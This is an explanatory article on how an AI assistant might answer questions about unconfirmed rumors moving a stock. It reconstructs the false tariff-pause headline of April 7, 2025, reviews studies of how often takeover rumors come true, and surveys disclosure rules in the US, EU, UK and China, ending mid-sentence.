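# How an AI assistant should answer questions about unconfirmed reports that are moving a stock

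## What happens when a stock moves on a report nobody has confirmed?

Share prices often move on a report before anyone in a position to know has confirmed or denied it. For example, someone posts on social media that a company is in takeover talks, and its shares rise sharply within minutes. A person who owns the stock, or is thinking of buying it, asks an AI assistant (a conversational system, usually with access to web search), "Why is this stock up 12%?" The assistant has to reply while the report could still prove true, false or partly true, and the user may trade on the reply long before anyone finds out which.

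A rumor is a specific claim that circulates without confirmation from the company concerned or another body able to confirm it. Rumors can be accurate, and how an assistant should treat a new one depends a good deal on the base rate, which is the share of past rumors of the same kind that came true. The origin of a rumor is its first traceable publication. Sources are independent if they obtained the claim separately, so ten articles that all quote one post count as one source. An official disclosure is a statement by the company, an exchange, a regulator or a government through its recognized channel. Material information is information that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to trade, and a takeover bid is the standard example. Amplification is an increase in a claim's reach or credibility caused by repeating it.

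### April 7, 2025

One Monday morning in 2025 illustrates all of these. The rumor concerned the whole US stock market, whereas users will usually ask about a single company, but reporters have reconstructed the events almost to the minute.

President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on April 2, and stocks fell for days. At about 8:30 a.m. New York time on April 7, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett began with "yeah" and then said "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide." The Washington Examiner (2025) took the "yeah" as a likely acknowledgment of the question, and the rest of the reply was noncommittal. According to The New European, the interview did not move markets at the time. More than an hour and a half later, accounts on X posted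 that Hassett had said Trump was "considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for all countries except China."

Most of the timeline below comes from CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025), Czopek's fact-check *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (2025), and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

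| New York time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 8:30 | Hassett's interview on Fox News | Czopek |
| 10:09 | The market starts to climb | Czopek |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an anonymous X account with about 700 followers, posts the claim | Czopek |
| 10:12 | T3 Live, another X account, posts the same headline; traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange | Wealth Professional; CNN |
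| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg," an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers and no tie to Bloomberg News, posts it too | Czopek |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear | Czopek |
| 10:15 | Anchors on the business channel CNBC read the headline on air | CNN |
| by 10:18 | CNBC shows it in an on-screen banner | Wealth Professional |
| 10:19 or 10:20 | The news agency Reuters sends the claim out, citing CNBC | CNN; Wealth Professional |
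| 10:33 | A CNBC reporter relays the White House press secretary's denial | Czopek |
| by 10:38 | A White House account on X denies the claim | Czopek |
| 12:28 p.m. | Reuters formally withdraws its alert | CNN |

CNBC probably did the most to make the claim credible. Its anchors could see the market surging and were looking for a cause. Carl Quintanilla said, "I think we can go with this headline," and his colleague David Faber immediately added that they were still trying to establish where it came from. According to Wealth Professional, an employee off camera wrongly believed that somebody had confirmed the report and put it in the banner. The banner presented the claim as fact, in capital letters and without Faber's caveat. Reuters (2025) then drew on that banner, according to its own withdrawal notice.

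The White House took about 20 minutes to respond, and Associated Press' *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) describes it as initially "as confused as everyone else." Roberts' *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (2025), published the same day, puts the denial an hour after the "Walter Bloomberg" post, but the timestamps collected by the other sources contradict this.

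### How large was the swing?

Published figures for the same half hour range from 6% to almost 10%, and from $2.4 trillion to $6 trillion, mostly because each source started counting from a different point.

Choe, Kurtenbach and McHugh (2025), in *The S&P 500 is flirting with dreaded bear market territory*, report that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 4.7% below its previous close soon after the opening, then rose to 3.4% above it. That is a swing of 8.1 percentage points, or a rise of about 8.5% from the low. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) reports an 8% swing in about 30 minutes, and Roberts reports that the index rose more than 7%. But the low came before the rumor, and CNN notes that stocks were already recovering. Axios says most stocks were down 2% to 4% just before the headlines crossed. The rise from there to the peak was roughly 5.5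 to 7.5 points, which fits the 6% in Babel's *FT*, a summary of the Financial Times' reporting. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports a rise of almost 10% between 10:05 and 10:15. That exceeds the S&P 500's entire climb from low to high, so the figure either describes other shares or is too large.

Dow Jones Market Data figures cited by NPR and Wealth Professional show that the S&P 500 added $2.4 trillion in value between 10:08 and 10:18. By 10:41 it had lost $2.5 trillion. The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter quoted by California Insider, reported a $6 trillion swing in half an hour, more than those two moves combined. The index closed down 0.2%, so a user who compared only closing prices would have seen almost no change, even though the day had the widest trading range since March 2020.

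### The price, the headline and the denial

The market was rising before the earliest public post of the headline that reporters could find. The New European dates a small rally to about 9:45 and an acceleration to 10:09. According to Babel, Financial Times reporters found nothing earlier than Hammer Capital's post at 10:11. The person behind that account said trading desks had been sending the headline around since 10:09, but would not elaborate. The owner of "Walter Bloomberg" told the Wall Street Journal that he saw it on X at 10:09, two minutes before the earliest known post. A private chat or a paid news feed may therefore have carried the claim first. Or the market may simply have been bouncing, and traders used the headline to explain the rise afterward. Czopek still called the origin unclear on April 8, 2025. Lead Stories' *NO EVIDENCE Trump Was Prepared To Pause Tariffs On All But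 China* (2025) names "Walter Bloomberg" as the origin, but two other accounts had posted the claim before it.

That ordering matters because people used the price as evidence for the claim. The owner of "Walter Bloomberg" looked for the story on the main news wires, found nothing, and posted it anyway: "Given the market movement (+4.5%), I deemed the headline reliable." This reasoning is circular, because traders who believe a false report push the price up just as far as traders who believe a true one. The jump is evidence that traders believed the report, but only weak evidence that it was true. A user who asks why a stock is up 12% could make the same mistake, because they want an explanation and a rumor that matches the size and direction of the move will seem to fit.

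By 10:20 the claim also looked well supported. Someone searching for it could have found it reported by "Walter Bloomberg," T3 Live, dozens of other X accounts with blue verification badges (which anyone can buy), a national business channel and an international news agency. None of them had a source that anyone has been able to trace. "Walter Bloomberg" said the headline came from Reuters, Hammer Capital pointed to Reuters and CNBC, Reuters cited CNBC, and CNBC would not tell NPR where it had found the claim. CNN points out that the Reuters alert came out only at 10:19, after both X accounts had posted. There was at most one independent source, and arguably none, since the only thing anybody could check, the Fox interview, did not contain the statement.

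The claim changed as it was repeated. FXStreet's *White House* (2025) says news outlets reported that Hassett had told CNBC about the pause, although he had been speaking on Fox and had not said it there either. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR that verification is slow partly because the original source of a claim is often hard to find. Still, ForexLive flagged the missing source at 10:14, one minute after the largest X account had posted the claim and one minute before CNBC aired it. By then, anyone who looked for the claim's origin instead of counting mentions could have found reason to doubt it.

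The pause happened two days later, after the White House had repeatedly denied the idea. Sherman (2025), in *Trump said he wasn't looking at pausing tariffs*, lists the denials: the press secretary's "fake news" on April 7, Trump's "we're not looking at that" the same day, and another from the press secretary on April 8, when she said she had just spoken to him. Shortly after 1 p.m. on April 9, Trump announced a 90-day pause for nearly every country except China. The order (*Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment*, Federal Register, 2025) suspended the country-specific tariffs until July 9, put a 10% rate in their place, and raised the rate on China to 125%. The S&P 500 rose 9.5% that day. *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) puts the average stock's gain at about 8.3%.

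It would be wrong to conclude that the headline had been right all along. It attributed a statement to Hassett, and he had not made it; the White House's post on X denied exactly that, and attached the clip. Whether Trump was already weighing a pause on April 7 is murkier. He said on April 9 that he had been thinking about one "over the last few days," which may or may not reach back to Monday. And whether a pause would come was a question about the future, which no denial on Monday could close. An assistant that had run these together on April 7 and told a user that there would be no pause would have been wrong within 48 hours, with an official statement to cite for it. (A listed company's denial has a different legal weight from a White House post, but it too describes the moment at which the company makes it.)

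### How an assistant meets such a moment

A language model learns from text collected up to some date. Anthropic publishes some of the instructions it places before conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, says the model's reliable knowledge ends in June 2026. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November 9, puts the limit at the end of May. A user who asked Claude Opus 5 about a stock in early December 2026 was therefore asking about a company whose last six months were missing from the model's training. Both sets of instructions tell the model that it "neither confirms nor denies" later claims that it cannot verify without a search. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the published versions apply to some chats with web search turned off, so they are evidence of how the company wants the model to behave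 when it has only its memory.

The Opus 5 instructions also show a partial remedy. They include a short notice that access to two other Claude models was suspended in June 2026, after the model's training. The model is meant to treat this as fact, with the caveat that things may have changed since. Such a notice works for an event that a company expects to come up in conversation for months, but not for a headline that is four minutes old.

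The assistant depends on retrieval for that, which means searching for pages and giving their text to the model. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may start a search by itself when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to search providers. After reviewing the first results, it may send narrower queries before the model writes an answer, which may include citations. OpenAI warns that results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect," and advises users to check when a source was published or updated.

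If the user's question or the first search results contain the rumor, an assistant that rewrites its query to be narrower will tend to use the rumor's own words, and pages that repeat the rumor match those words best. On April 7, for example, a search for Hassett and a 90-day pause would have used the words of the false headline.

The pages a search returns also differ in age, and their dates do not always make that clear. At 10:25 that morning, the CNBC report, the Reuters story and ForexLive's warning were online, but no denial was. By 10:40 the denial was online too, but Reuters did not formally withdraw its story for almost two more hours. Some pages have changed since they first appeared. The FXStreet article's URL still contains the false claim, though the headline and text now report the White House's denial, and a search index that had stored an early copy could keep serving it. Czopek's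 fact-check rated the claim false on April 8, and an assistant that retrieved it that evening would have found no credible report that the administration had ever publicly considered a pause. A day later the page supported a quite different answer, and it now opens with an editor's note on the real pause.

An assistant's reply therefore reflects only the information available when the model wrote it. Editors at Reuters could withdraw a story and notify everyone who had received it, but a reply in a chat window stays the same, and the user usually learns of a correction only by asking again.

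### Four aims that pull against each other

Users want a quick answer because the price is moving as they ask. On April 7, 18 minutes passed between CNBC's first mention of the claim and the first reported denial. Almost the entire rise and much of the fall happened in or around that interval. An assistant that declined to discuss the claim until an official had spoken would have been silent just when people had reason to ask.

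Relying on official disclosures has the opposite effect. Jane Kirtley, who teaches media ethics and law at the University of Minnesota, told Czopek that the "missing piece" in the coverage was a response from the White House before publication. Waiting for that response would have kept an assistant from repeating a false claim. But official bodies can be slow, and the White House's silence during those first 20 minutes reflected confusion, so an assistant could not have treated it as confirmation or denial. After the denial, an assistant that treated the official word as final would have been right about Hassett but unprepared for what happened on Wednesday.

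The third aim is calibrated uncertainty, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies. For example, about 30% of the claims that an assistant gives a 30% chance should come true. Calibration is the most useful of the three aims to a user deciding whether to trade, but it conflicts with both of the others. Tracing a claim to its origin slows the answer. A calibrated assistant would also sometimes have to keep a probability well above zero despite a flat official denial, which is uncomfortable for the company that runs the assistant and easy to mistake for gullibility.

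The last aim is to avoid helping a manipulator. Market manipulation means deliberately misleading other traders, for instance with false reports, to profit from the price change. Most reporting on April 7 pointed to a misreading of the interview, and nobody has shown that a trader planted the claim. Other cases look more deliberate. Jones (2025), in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock*, recalls that Twitter's shares jumped more than 8% in 2015 after a fake story, laid out to look like Bloomberg's, claimed a $31 billion takeover offer. In the first few minutes, an assistant cannot tell a misreading from a planted story. Repeating the claim to everyone who asks would amplify it further, after the X accounts, the banner and the wire story, but leaving it out would withhold the most likely explanation of the price move from a user who has probably already seen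 the headline.

When a person asks whether to make a trade, Anthropic wants Claude to supply facts for the person's own decision and to avoid confident recommendations. This guidance leaves open which facts to supply about an unconfirmed claim. Even a careful reply can help someone who planted a report to get people to buy the stock. A user who hears that a takeover report is unconfirmed and has perhaps a 30% chance of being true may still reasonably decide to buy.

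## How often do such rumors turn out to be true?

A realistic estimate is that 30% of takeover rumors that start in a newspaper turn out to be true. *Rumor Has It* (Ahern and Sosyura, 2015) tracked 501 press rumors of mergers or acquisitions, and a third were followed by a public bid for the company within a year. Other estimates for takeover rumors range from about 10% to 72%, mainly because researchers collected different rumors and counted different outcomes as "true." There is much less evidence on rumors about regulators, executives or earnings.

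### 501 merger rumors

Ahern and Sosyura searched the 33 largest US newspapers from 2000 to 2011 for articles that combined a word such as "takeover" or "bid" with one such as "rumor" or "talks." Newspapers usually credit the outlet that had a story first, so the researchers could follow the credits back to an article that cited no other outlet, which they called the "scoop." They then searched a database of merger bids for a public bid for the company within a year of the scoop, whether or not the deal later went through. They found one in 167 cases, or 33.3%.

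Only 15.8% of the rumors came true within a month, and 27.5% within six months. So a rumor with no bid after a month had about a 21% chance of one in the next eleven months, and a rumor with no bid after six months had an 8% chance in the next six. The rate also varied by year, from 24% for rumors that first appeared in 2003 to 49% for those from 2005. Only 15% of all the rumors correctly named the company that went on to bid, partly because many named no bidder.

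On the day of the scoop, the target (the company that might be bought) outperformed a broad US stock index by an average of 4.3 percentage points. The difference was 6.9 points for accurate rumors (6.7 in the paper's introduction) and 3.0 for inaccurate ones, so investors could tell them apart to some extent. On average they still seem to have paid too much, since the typical target lost 1.4% over the next ten trading days, though that estimate is shaky (p = 0.06). The loss after inaccurate rumors was larger and clearer, at 2.7%.

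### What a missing bid means

The other two thirds are not necessarily false. A reporter may correctly write that two companies are in talks, and the talks may then collapse without either company announcing them. Ahern and Sosyura count such a report as inaccurate, as they do when a bid comes more than a year later. They argue that readers care whether a merger is coming, and that a literal definition would make almost any rumor accurate, because someone had suggested the merger.

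They also tested whether collapsed talks could distort their comparison of famous and obscure targets. They couldn't observe private talks, so they looked at public bids that the bidder later withdrew, and found that bids for famous companies failed no more often than others. This supports the comparison but doesn't show how many of the 334 "inaccurate" rumors described real negotiations.

The definition can also be too generous. A newspaper that names the wrong bidder gets credit if a different company bids eleven months later, and some of these targets would presumably have attracted a bid anyway. An assistant that uses the one-third figure should therefore say that it measures how often a public bid followed within a year. The probability that the two companies are talking today could be higher or lower.

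### Which reports were more accurate?

The researchers estimated how various features of a report changed the odds of a bid. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of one third means odds of 1 to 2.) The table shows their regression coefficients converted into multipliers, so a value of 2 means the feature doubled the odds, with the other features in the same regression held fixed.

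| Feature | Odds of a bid multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Article describes the companies as in talks, compared with pure speculation | 3.74 |
| Target confirms the rumor, compared with declining to comment | 3.43 |
| Article names a takeover price | 1.95 |
| Each additional possible bidder in the article | 1.10 |
| Each additional percentage point of "weak modal" words | 0.43 |
| Reporter studied journalism | 3.24 |
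| Reporter specializes in the target's industry | 1.81 |
| Reporter is 41 instead of 32 | 1.41 |
| Target owns one of the world's most valuable brands | 0.61 |
| Target is larger by one standard deviation | 0.57 |

The figures for industry specialists and valuable brands are only weakly significant. They also come from three separate regressions (on the article, the reporter and the target), so multiplying them all together would be wrong.

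Weak modal words, which are hedges such as "maybe," "appears" and "conceivable," made up about 0.75% of the average article. Reporters understandably hedge more when they know less. The result for famous targets is less obvious, and Ahern and Sosyura explain it by the fact that stories about famous companies sell newspapers. In 1993 the *Seattle Times* asked on its front page whether General Electric could buy Boeing, the area's dominant employer. General Electric never bid, but a reader complained to the paper that the newspaper box outside his gate at work was empty for the first time he could remember. About 16% of the rumored targets owned one of the most valuable brands, compared with 0.5% of the companies in actual mergers. Users probably ask assistants about the same famous companies, for which one third is likely too high a starting point.

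About 92% of the scoops had anonymous sources, and anonymity was unrelated to accuracy. The newspaper's age, circulation and ownership were also unrelated to accuracy, but individual reporters' records differed. Bids followed 15 of the 24 scoops that Dennis Berman of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote or co-wrote. Articles that reported a denial by the target were somewhat less accurate, but there were only about 19, too few for a reliable estimate.

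Most of the useful features still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for the price move on the day of the rumor. Investors had therefore overlooked some of the information in the articles, so an assistant that reads the original report closely can learn something the price does not reflect. I would not extend this finding to anonymous posts on social media.

Anyone who invents a takeover story can invent an offer price too. Jia, Redigolo and colleagues (2020) found in *Can social media distort price discovery?* that heavy Twitter activity distorted stock prices more when a merger rumor included more details.

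### Other counts of takeover rumors

Four other sources give figures that an assistant might find in a search. *Takeover Rumors* (Chou, Tian and Yin, 2015) covers listed US companies that a commercial deals database had flagged as rumor targets. *Market reactions for targets of M&A rumours* (Yang and Chen, 2021) is a similar study of China. *Short-selling on corporate takeover rumors can pay off* (Bloomberg News, 2011) uses Bloomberg's own data, and *Does Speculative News Hurt Productivity?* (Andres, Bazhutov and colleagues, 2023) summarizes several later studies.

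| Source | Sample | What counted as true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahern and Sosyura | 501 press rumors, 2000–2011 | Public bid within a year | 33% |
| Chou and colleagues | 519 US companies, 1990–2008 | At least one formal bid | 49% |
| Yang and Chen | 848 rumors in China, 2004–2014 | Formal announcement, in some cases after more than a year | 72% |
| Bloomberg News | 717 companies, 2005–2010 | Company acquired | 14.5% |
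| Studies cited by Andres and colleagues | Various | Rumor "materialized" | 10–30% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in how the studies counted. Bloomberg News counted companies, so a company with five rumors appears once, and an acquisition is a stricter test than a bid. Chou and colleagues used a database that mainly records deals and may be more likely to flag a rumor when a deal follows. When they kept only companies whose rumor they could date in the *Wall Street Journal*, the share fell to 46%. Yang and Chen included transactions worth as little as one million yuan, which for a listed company can only mean a small stake or a minor asset.

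Disclosure rules may also affect how many rumors are false. In Yang and Chen's sample, the share of false rumors fell from 38% in 2008 to 17% in 2012, and they link the decline to a 2007 Chinese rule that made listed companies respond to rumors promptly and officially.

The low figures in later studies may reflect where rumors now begin. According to Andres and colleagues, Jia's team traced 70% of takeover rumors to opinion pieces or speculation in the press, on social media or on blogs. *Rumor rationales* (2018), an analysis of 2,074 first-published takeover rumors, found that most were inaccurate and that the justification an article gave for the rumor helped predict whether a bid would come. HEC Paris' *Why investors trade unverified rumors*, however, calls the fraction that come true "surprisingly large," especially where short-term traders own much of the stock. A third may well be a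 surprisingly large share for claims with anonymous sources, but most such rumors still lead to nothing within a year.

Whether trading on the rumors appears profitable also depends on the sample. Chou and colleagues found that buying every rumored target was profitable on average, whereas Bloomberg News found that betting against them was profitable. Andres and colleagues looked only at about 10,000 rumors that led to no bid within two years, and found an average loss of 4.7% between the second and the 180th day after the rumor.

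A current takeover rumor seems to have about a one in three chance of being true, as a starting estimate, if an established newspaper did its own reporting. If the rumor came from a blog or an unknown account, 10% to 30% is a safer estimate, probably toward the low end.

### Rumors about other events

In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026), Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues covered many more kinds of news. They used language models to label 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 US stocks from 2023 to 2026, then grouped the articles into events by stock, day and topic. A non-rumor event on the same stock and topic followed 94% of the 18,618 rumor events within 60 trading days, typically two days later.

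A later event counted toward the 94% if it merely shared a broad label with the rumor, such as "legal and regulatory," so it could be a denial or a different lawsuit. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many rumors came true. On the day of the rumor, the average stock in the study moved 0.36% in the direction the rumor suggested. The average move was 0.55% for legal and regulatory rumors, 0.24% for mergers and 0.13% for product launches. Prices barely moved further on the day of the later news. These moves are far smaller than the 4.3% in Ahern and Sosyura's sample, probably because many of the events were follow-up coverage of stories that traders already knew.

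None of these studies measures how often rumors about regulatory decisions, executive departures or earnings come true, so an assistant that applied the takeover rate to them would be guessing. Every chief executive leaves eventually, so a departure rumor has no meaningful base rate without a deadline. An earnings rumor, by contrast, usually resolves on a known date. For a regulatory decision, the regulator's record in similar cases may be a better starting point than the record of rumors. Until someone counts the outcomes, giving no number, or a wide range with the reason for it, is more honest than reusing the precise rate for takeovers.

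### Calibration, and one worked update

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, is a property of many answers together. If an assistant gives a rumor a 30% chance and the bid arrives the next morning, that alone does not show that the 30% was wrong. (How to score a large set of such forecasts is a matter for testing.)

Calibration is not enough to make an answer useful. An assistant that had said "33%" about every rumor in Ahern and Sosyura's sample would have been calibrated, but its users would not have learned which rumors were more likely to be true. To do better, it has to give some rumors a higher figure and others a lower one, and each figure still has to match the share of those rumors that come true.

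Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a rumor will come true, given a new piece of evidence, equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times as often the evidence accompanies rumors that come true as rumors that do not.

Suppose that the evidence is a named takeover price. Ahern and Sosyura found one in 38.6% of the articles. Their tables do not split this figure by outcome, but the odds multiplier of 1.95 makes it possible to estimate the split. Let *a* be the share of accurate rumors that name a price, and *b* the share of inaccurate ones. Then:

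- (1/3)*a* + (2/3)*b* = 0.386
- [*a*/(1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b*/(1 − *b*)] = 1.95

The solution is *a* ≈ 0.49 and *b* ≈ 0.33. If the article names a price, the likelihood ratio is 0.49/0.33, or about 1.48. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.5 by 1.48 gives odds of 0.74, which is a probability of 0.74/1.74, or about 43%. If the article names no price, the ratio is 0.51/0.67, or about 0.76, and the probability falls to about 28%.

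So a named price raises the estimate from 33% to 43%, which is useful but not decisive. The calculation is approximate because it substitutes a multiplier from a regression that holds other features fixed for the raw association. Overlap between features is a bigger practical problem. Articles that name a price probably also tend to name bidders and describe advanced talks, and an assistant that treated each of these as fresh evidence could reach an estimate of 80% or 90% when all of them came from one well-informed source.

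### The probability implied by a price

A price move can also be used to estimate the chance that a rumor is true. Suppose a stock traded at $100 before a takeover report, now trades at $112, and would rise to $130 on a confirmed bid. The price has risen $12 of a possible $30, which suggests that traders put the chance of a bid at about 40%. Ahern and Sosyura use the same reasoning. They write the rumor-day return as *r*₀ = *p* × *r*ₐ, where *p* is the chance that the rumor is true and *r*ₐ is the return expected on an official announcement, so *p* = *r*₀/*r*ₐ.

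The formula assumes that the stock would go back to $100 if no bid came. More generally, the implied probability is the current price minus the price without a bid, divided by the price with a bid minus the price without one. Small changes to these inputs matter a great deal:

- **Earlier run-up.** If the shares had already climbed from $94 because traders had heard the story privately, the price without a bid is $94. The implied probability is then 18/36, or 50%.
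- **Unrelated news.** If $5 of the day's gain came from good earnings, the price without a bid is $105, and the implied probability is 7/25, or 28%.

The price a stock would reach if a bid were made is also uncertain. Ahern and Sosyura used 2,555 actual bids to estimate the announcement return from the target's size, its industry and the year, but their model explained only about 9% of the variation. For a single company, the model's estimate is not much better than the average return.

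Their averages show how unstable the result can be. They put the usual abnormal return for merger targets at 15–20%. Dividing the average rumor-day return of 4.3% by that range gives an implied probability of 21–29%, which is too low, since a third of the rumors came true. If the 3.1% that the average target gained over the previous 20 trading days is added to the rumor-day return, the implied probability rises to 37–49%, which is too high.

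Overreaction is harder to correct for, because an assistant cannot detect it on the day of the rumor. Jia and colleagues found that merger rumors with more Twitter activity produced larger immediate price moves, although the activity was unrelated to whether the merger happened. The distortion reversed only after eight weeks. In Chou and colleagues' sample, rumor-day returns were nearly the same for targets that later received a bid (5.2%) and those that did not (5.0%), but the run-up over the preceding 21 trading days differed, at 8.7% and 2.5%. Ahern and Sosyura found roughly the reverse, with a clear difference on the rumor day and no statistically reliable one before it. It is therefore unsettled whether the rumor-day return or the earlier run-up helps predict a bid.

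The tariff headline of April 7, 2025 is an extreme case. It reported a statement that Hassett had never made, and the S&P 500 rose roughly 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points around it. Dividing that rise by the index's 9.5% gain on the day of the real pause gives an implied probability of 58–79% that the report was true.

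## What can official disclosures settle?

A company knows whether it is in takeover talks and can face lawsuits and fines for lying about them, so an assistant should check the company's own announcements first when a rumor moves its stock. A clear statement there may quickly answer the user's question. Often, though, the assistant will find nothing, because US companies rarely have to respond to rumors, and companies in the European Union have had to disclose less about negotiations since June 2026. The assistant therefore has to know how to interpret silence or a partial answer.

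### What US companies have to disclose

Between quarterly reports, US listed companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K. The form lists the events that must be reported, such as signing a major agreement or the departure of a chief executive, and companies generally have four business days to file. The list does not include receiving a takeover approach or negotiating a merger, so a company can talk to a bidder for months without filing anything. If it signs a deal on a Monday, the form is not due until Friday, although most companies announce a merger by press release much sooner. An assistant that finds no 8-K on the day of a rumor has therefore learned very little about whether the rumor is true.

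Another SEC rule, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), requires a company that gives analysts or investors material information to give it to the public at the same time, or promptly afterward if the disclosure was an accident. Since 2013 the SEC has accepted social media posts as public disclosure, provided that the company has told investors which accounts it will use. An executive's personal account can therefore qualify at one company but not at another. Regulation FD does not require a company to answer a rumor that it did not start.

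The stock exchanges ask companies to disclose more. Under New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) Rule 202.03, a company must make "a frank and explicit announcement" if rumors or unusual trading indicate that news of an impending development has leaked. It should also promptly deny or clarify false rumors. Nasdaq's guidance is similar but less strict. An exchange can halt a stock or, in extreme cases, delist it, but investors generally cannot sue a company for breaking an exchange rule. In *Greenfield v. Heublein, Inc.*, a 1984 merger case, one judge wrote in a separate opinion that an NYSE inquiry created no legal duty to disclose, and that the company could have stayed silent or answered "no comment."

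Exchange rules can also delay a response by a few minutes. According to the National Law Review, companies must notify the NYSE at least ten minutes before they release material news, or a statement about an unfounded rumor that could cause unusual trading. A company that decides at 11:00 to deny a rumor may therefore have to wait until 11:10. After the market closes, the NYSE bars companies from publishing material news until 4:05 p.m. or until the stock's official closing price is published, whichever comes first, with an exception for accidental disclosures under Regulation FD.

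### *Basic v. Levinson*

The leading US case on denials of merger talks is *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision available on FindLaw. In September 1976, Combustion Engineering began talking to Basic, a smaller manufacturer, about a merger. Basic publicly denied being in merger negotiations three times in 1977 and 1978. On December 18, 1978, it asked the NYSE to suspend trading in its shares and said that another company had "approached" it. Two days later, it announced that its board had approved an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial and before the suspension sued, arguing that the denials had kept the price down. The trial court found that no negotiations were under way at the time of the first denial, but that negotiations were under way at the time of the second and third.

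The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event such as a merger depends on how probable the event is and how much it would matter to the company. It rejected Basic's argument that merger talks are not material until the two sides have agreed in principle on price and structure. Signs of probability include board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and direct negotiations. The size of the effect depends on factors such as the premium over the market price.

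For example, if a takeover would raise a stock by 40%, a 10% chance of one is worth about 4% of the share price, so a reasonable investor might well care about talks that will probably fail. The Court set no numerical threshold and sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Basic was liable. But a company in serious talks can no longer justify a flat denial just because it has not agreed on a price.

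The Court treated silence differently. A company with no duty to disclose does not mislead anyone by saying nothing, and "no comment" is generally "the functional equivalent of silence." Some had argued that "no comment" amounts to an admission. The Court replied in a footnote that this may be true if companies deny rumors when there are no talks and decline to comment when there are.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that "if." Suppose there is a one in three chance that talks are under way, and that every company in talks says "no comment." Let *d* be the share of companies *not* in talks that issue a denial, while the rest also say "no comment." The likelihood ratio for "no comment" is then 1/(1 − *d*):

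| Share of companies without talks that deny the rumor (*d*) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of talks after "no comment" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 83% |

Many companies say they never comment on market speculation, which puts them in the first row as long as they stick to it. An assistant can check whether a company does by looking up how it answered earlier rumors. If the company has flatly denied several and now declines to comment, the change is worth mentioning to the user.

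### Rules that require an answer

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires a company to disclose "inside information" as soon as possible, which roughly means precise, nonpublic information likely to move the price significantly. Until June 2026, an intermediate step such as a round of negotiations could count, and a company that wanted to keep it secret had to meet the conditions for delaying disclosure. The amended text on EUR-Lex, which has applied since June 5, requires the company to disclose only the final event in a "protracted process."

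The final event for an agreement is its signing, according to Eubelius' law firm summary *Listing Act* (2026). For a merger, it is the governing body's approval of the draft terms. Lexgo's *EU Listing Act* explains that the change was made because disclosing preliminary steps very early might mislead investors. The detailed list of final events took effect on July 19, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026).

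Companies may withhold the earlier steps only while they can keep them secret. If secrecy fails, they must disclose as soon as possible, and Article 17 explicitly covers a rumor that is "sufficiently accurate" to indicate a leak. Presumably, a report that correctly names the bidder and the price would meet this test, and a remark that the company "could be a target" would not. A company that is not in talks has nothing to disclose. Continued silence after a detailed rumor is therefore some evidence against the rumor, and better evidence than in the United States. That evidence is still weak in the first few hours, partly because the company itself first judges whether the rumor is accurate enough.

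The new rules also make old denials less useful. A company that delays disclosing a final event must make sure that the information it withholds does not contrast with its latest public statement on the subject. But this condition does not apply to intermediate steps. Suppose a company truthfully denies in March that it is in talks, then starts talks in April. As long as the talks stay secret, Article 17 does not seem to require it to correct the denial. An assistant that cited the denial in May would have almost no evidence about whether the company was in talks by then.

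The UK has kept the older version of these rules. A&O Shearman's *EU MAR has moved on* (2026) confirms that companies there still have to disclose intermediate steps unless they qualify for a delay. The UK text of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) allows a delay only if, among other conditions, the delay is not likely to mislead the public.

Takeovers of UK companies also fall under the Takeover Code, which has a stricter rule on rumors. Once a bidder has approached the target's board, the Code requires an announcement if the target becomes the subject of rumor and speculation or its share price moves in an untoward way. The announcement normally names the bidder and gives it 28 days to announce a firm offer or walk away, unless the Takeover Panel, which administers the Code, extends the deadline. A bidder that walks away generally cannot return for six months. If a newspaper reports an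 approach to a UK company and a full trading day passes without an announcement, an assistant has reason to lower its estimate that the report is true.

### China's mandatory clarifications

China goes further and requires companies to respond to false rumors. Since January 30, 2007, a listed company has had to publish a timely clarification when an unverified report spreads widely and could significantly affect its share price. The clarification must describe the rumor and state the facts. Penalties for failing to publish one range from public reprimands to market bans.

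Li, Walsh and colleagues, in *Rumor and Clarification*, matched 2,127 of these announcements from 2007 to 2022 with the rumors that prompted them. The median gap between rumor and announcement was two days, but the researchers excluded cases where both took effect on the same trading day, so the typical response was probably faster. Companies denied about 86% of the rumors. The researchers counted every denied rumor as false, so this figure cannot show how often companies told the truth. It also cannot be compared directly with the 72% of Chinese merger rumors that Yang and Chen counted as true, because mergers made up only 6.6% of the rumors in this sample.

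To measure the effect on prices, Li and colleagues used the size of a stock's daily abnormal return, ignoring its direction. The slowest to settle were good-news rumors that the company then denied:

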